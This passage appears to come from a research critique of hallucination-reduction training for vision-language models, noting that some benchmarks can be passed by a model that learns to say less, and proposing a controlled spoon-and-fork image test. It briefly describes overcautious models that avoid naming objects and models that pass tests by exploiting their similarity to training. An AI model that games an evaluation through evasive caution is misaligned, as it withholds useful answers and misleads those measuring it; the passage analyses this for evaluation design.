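The last result is the largest, but the test is very similar to the training. A model that has learned to say less could also pass it, because the correct response is to leave something out. NaturalBench is harder to pass by being cautious, since a model that always says "no" fails, and the gains there were small. Methods that train on changed images have the same problem as *HII-DPO* if the test uses the same kind of change. A model that can distinguish original photographs from masked copies has learned the training task, but it may still be unable to tell a spoon from a fork.

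None of these tests compares different sources of rejected responses while keeping the model and the rest of the training the same. A trainer could make this comparison by asking each trained model "What is beside the plate?" with the broccoli photograph, with an edited copy in which a fork replaces the spoon, and with no image. A model that relies on habit would give the same answer for both photographs and probably repeat it without an image. An overcautious model would name neither utensil. Only a model that uses the image would answer "a spoon" for the first photograph and "a fork" for the second, and say it cannot tell when there is no image.
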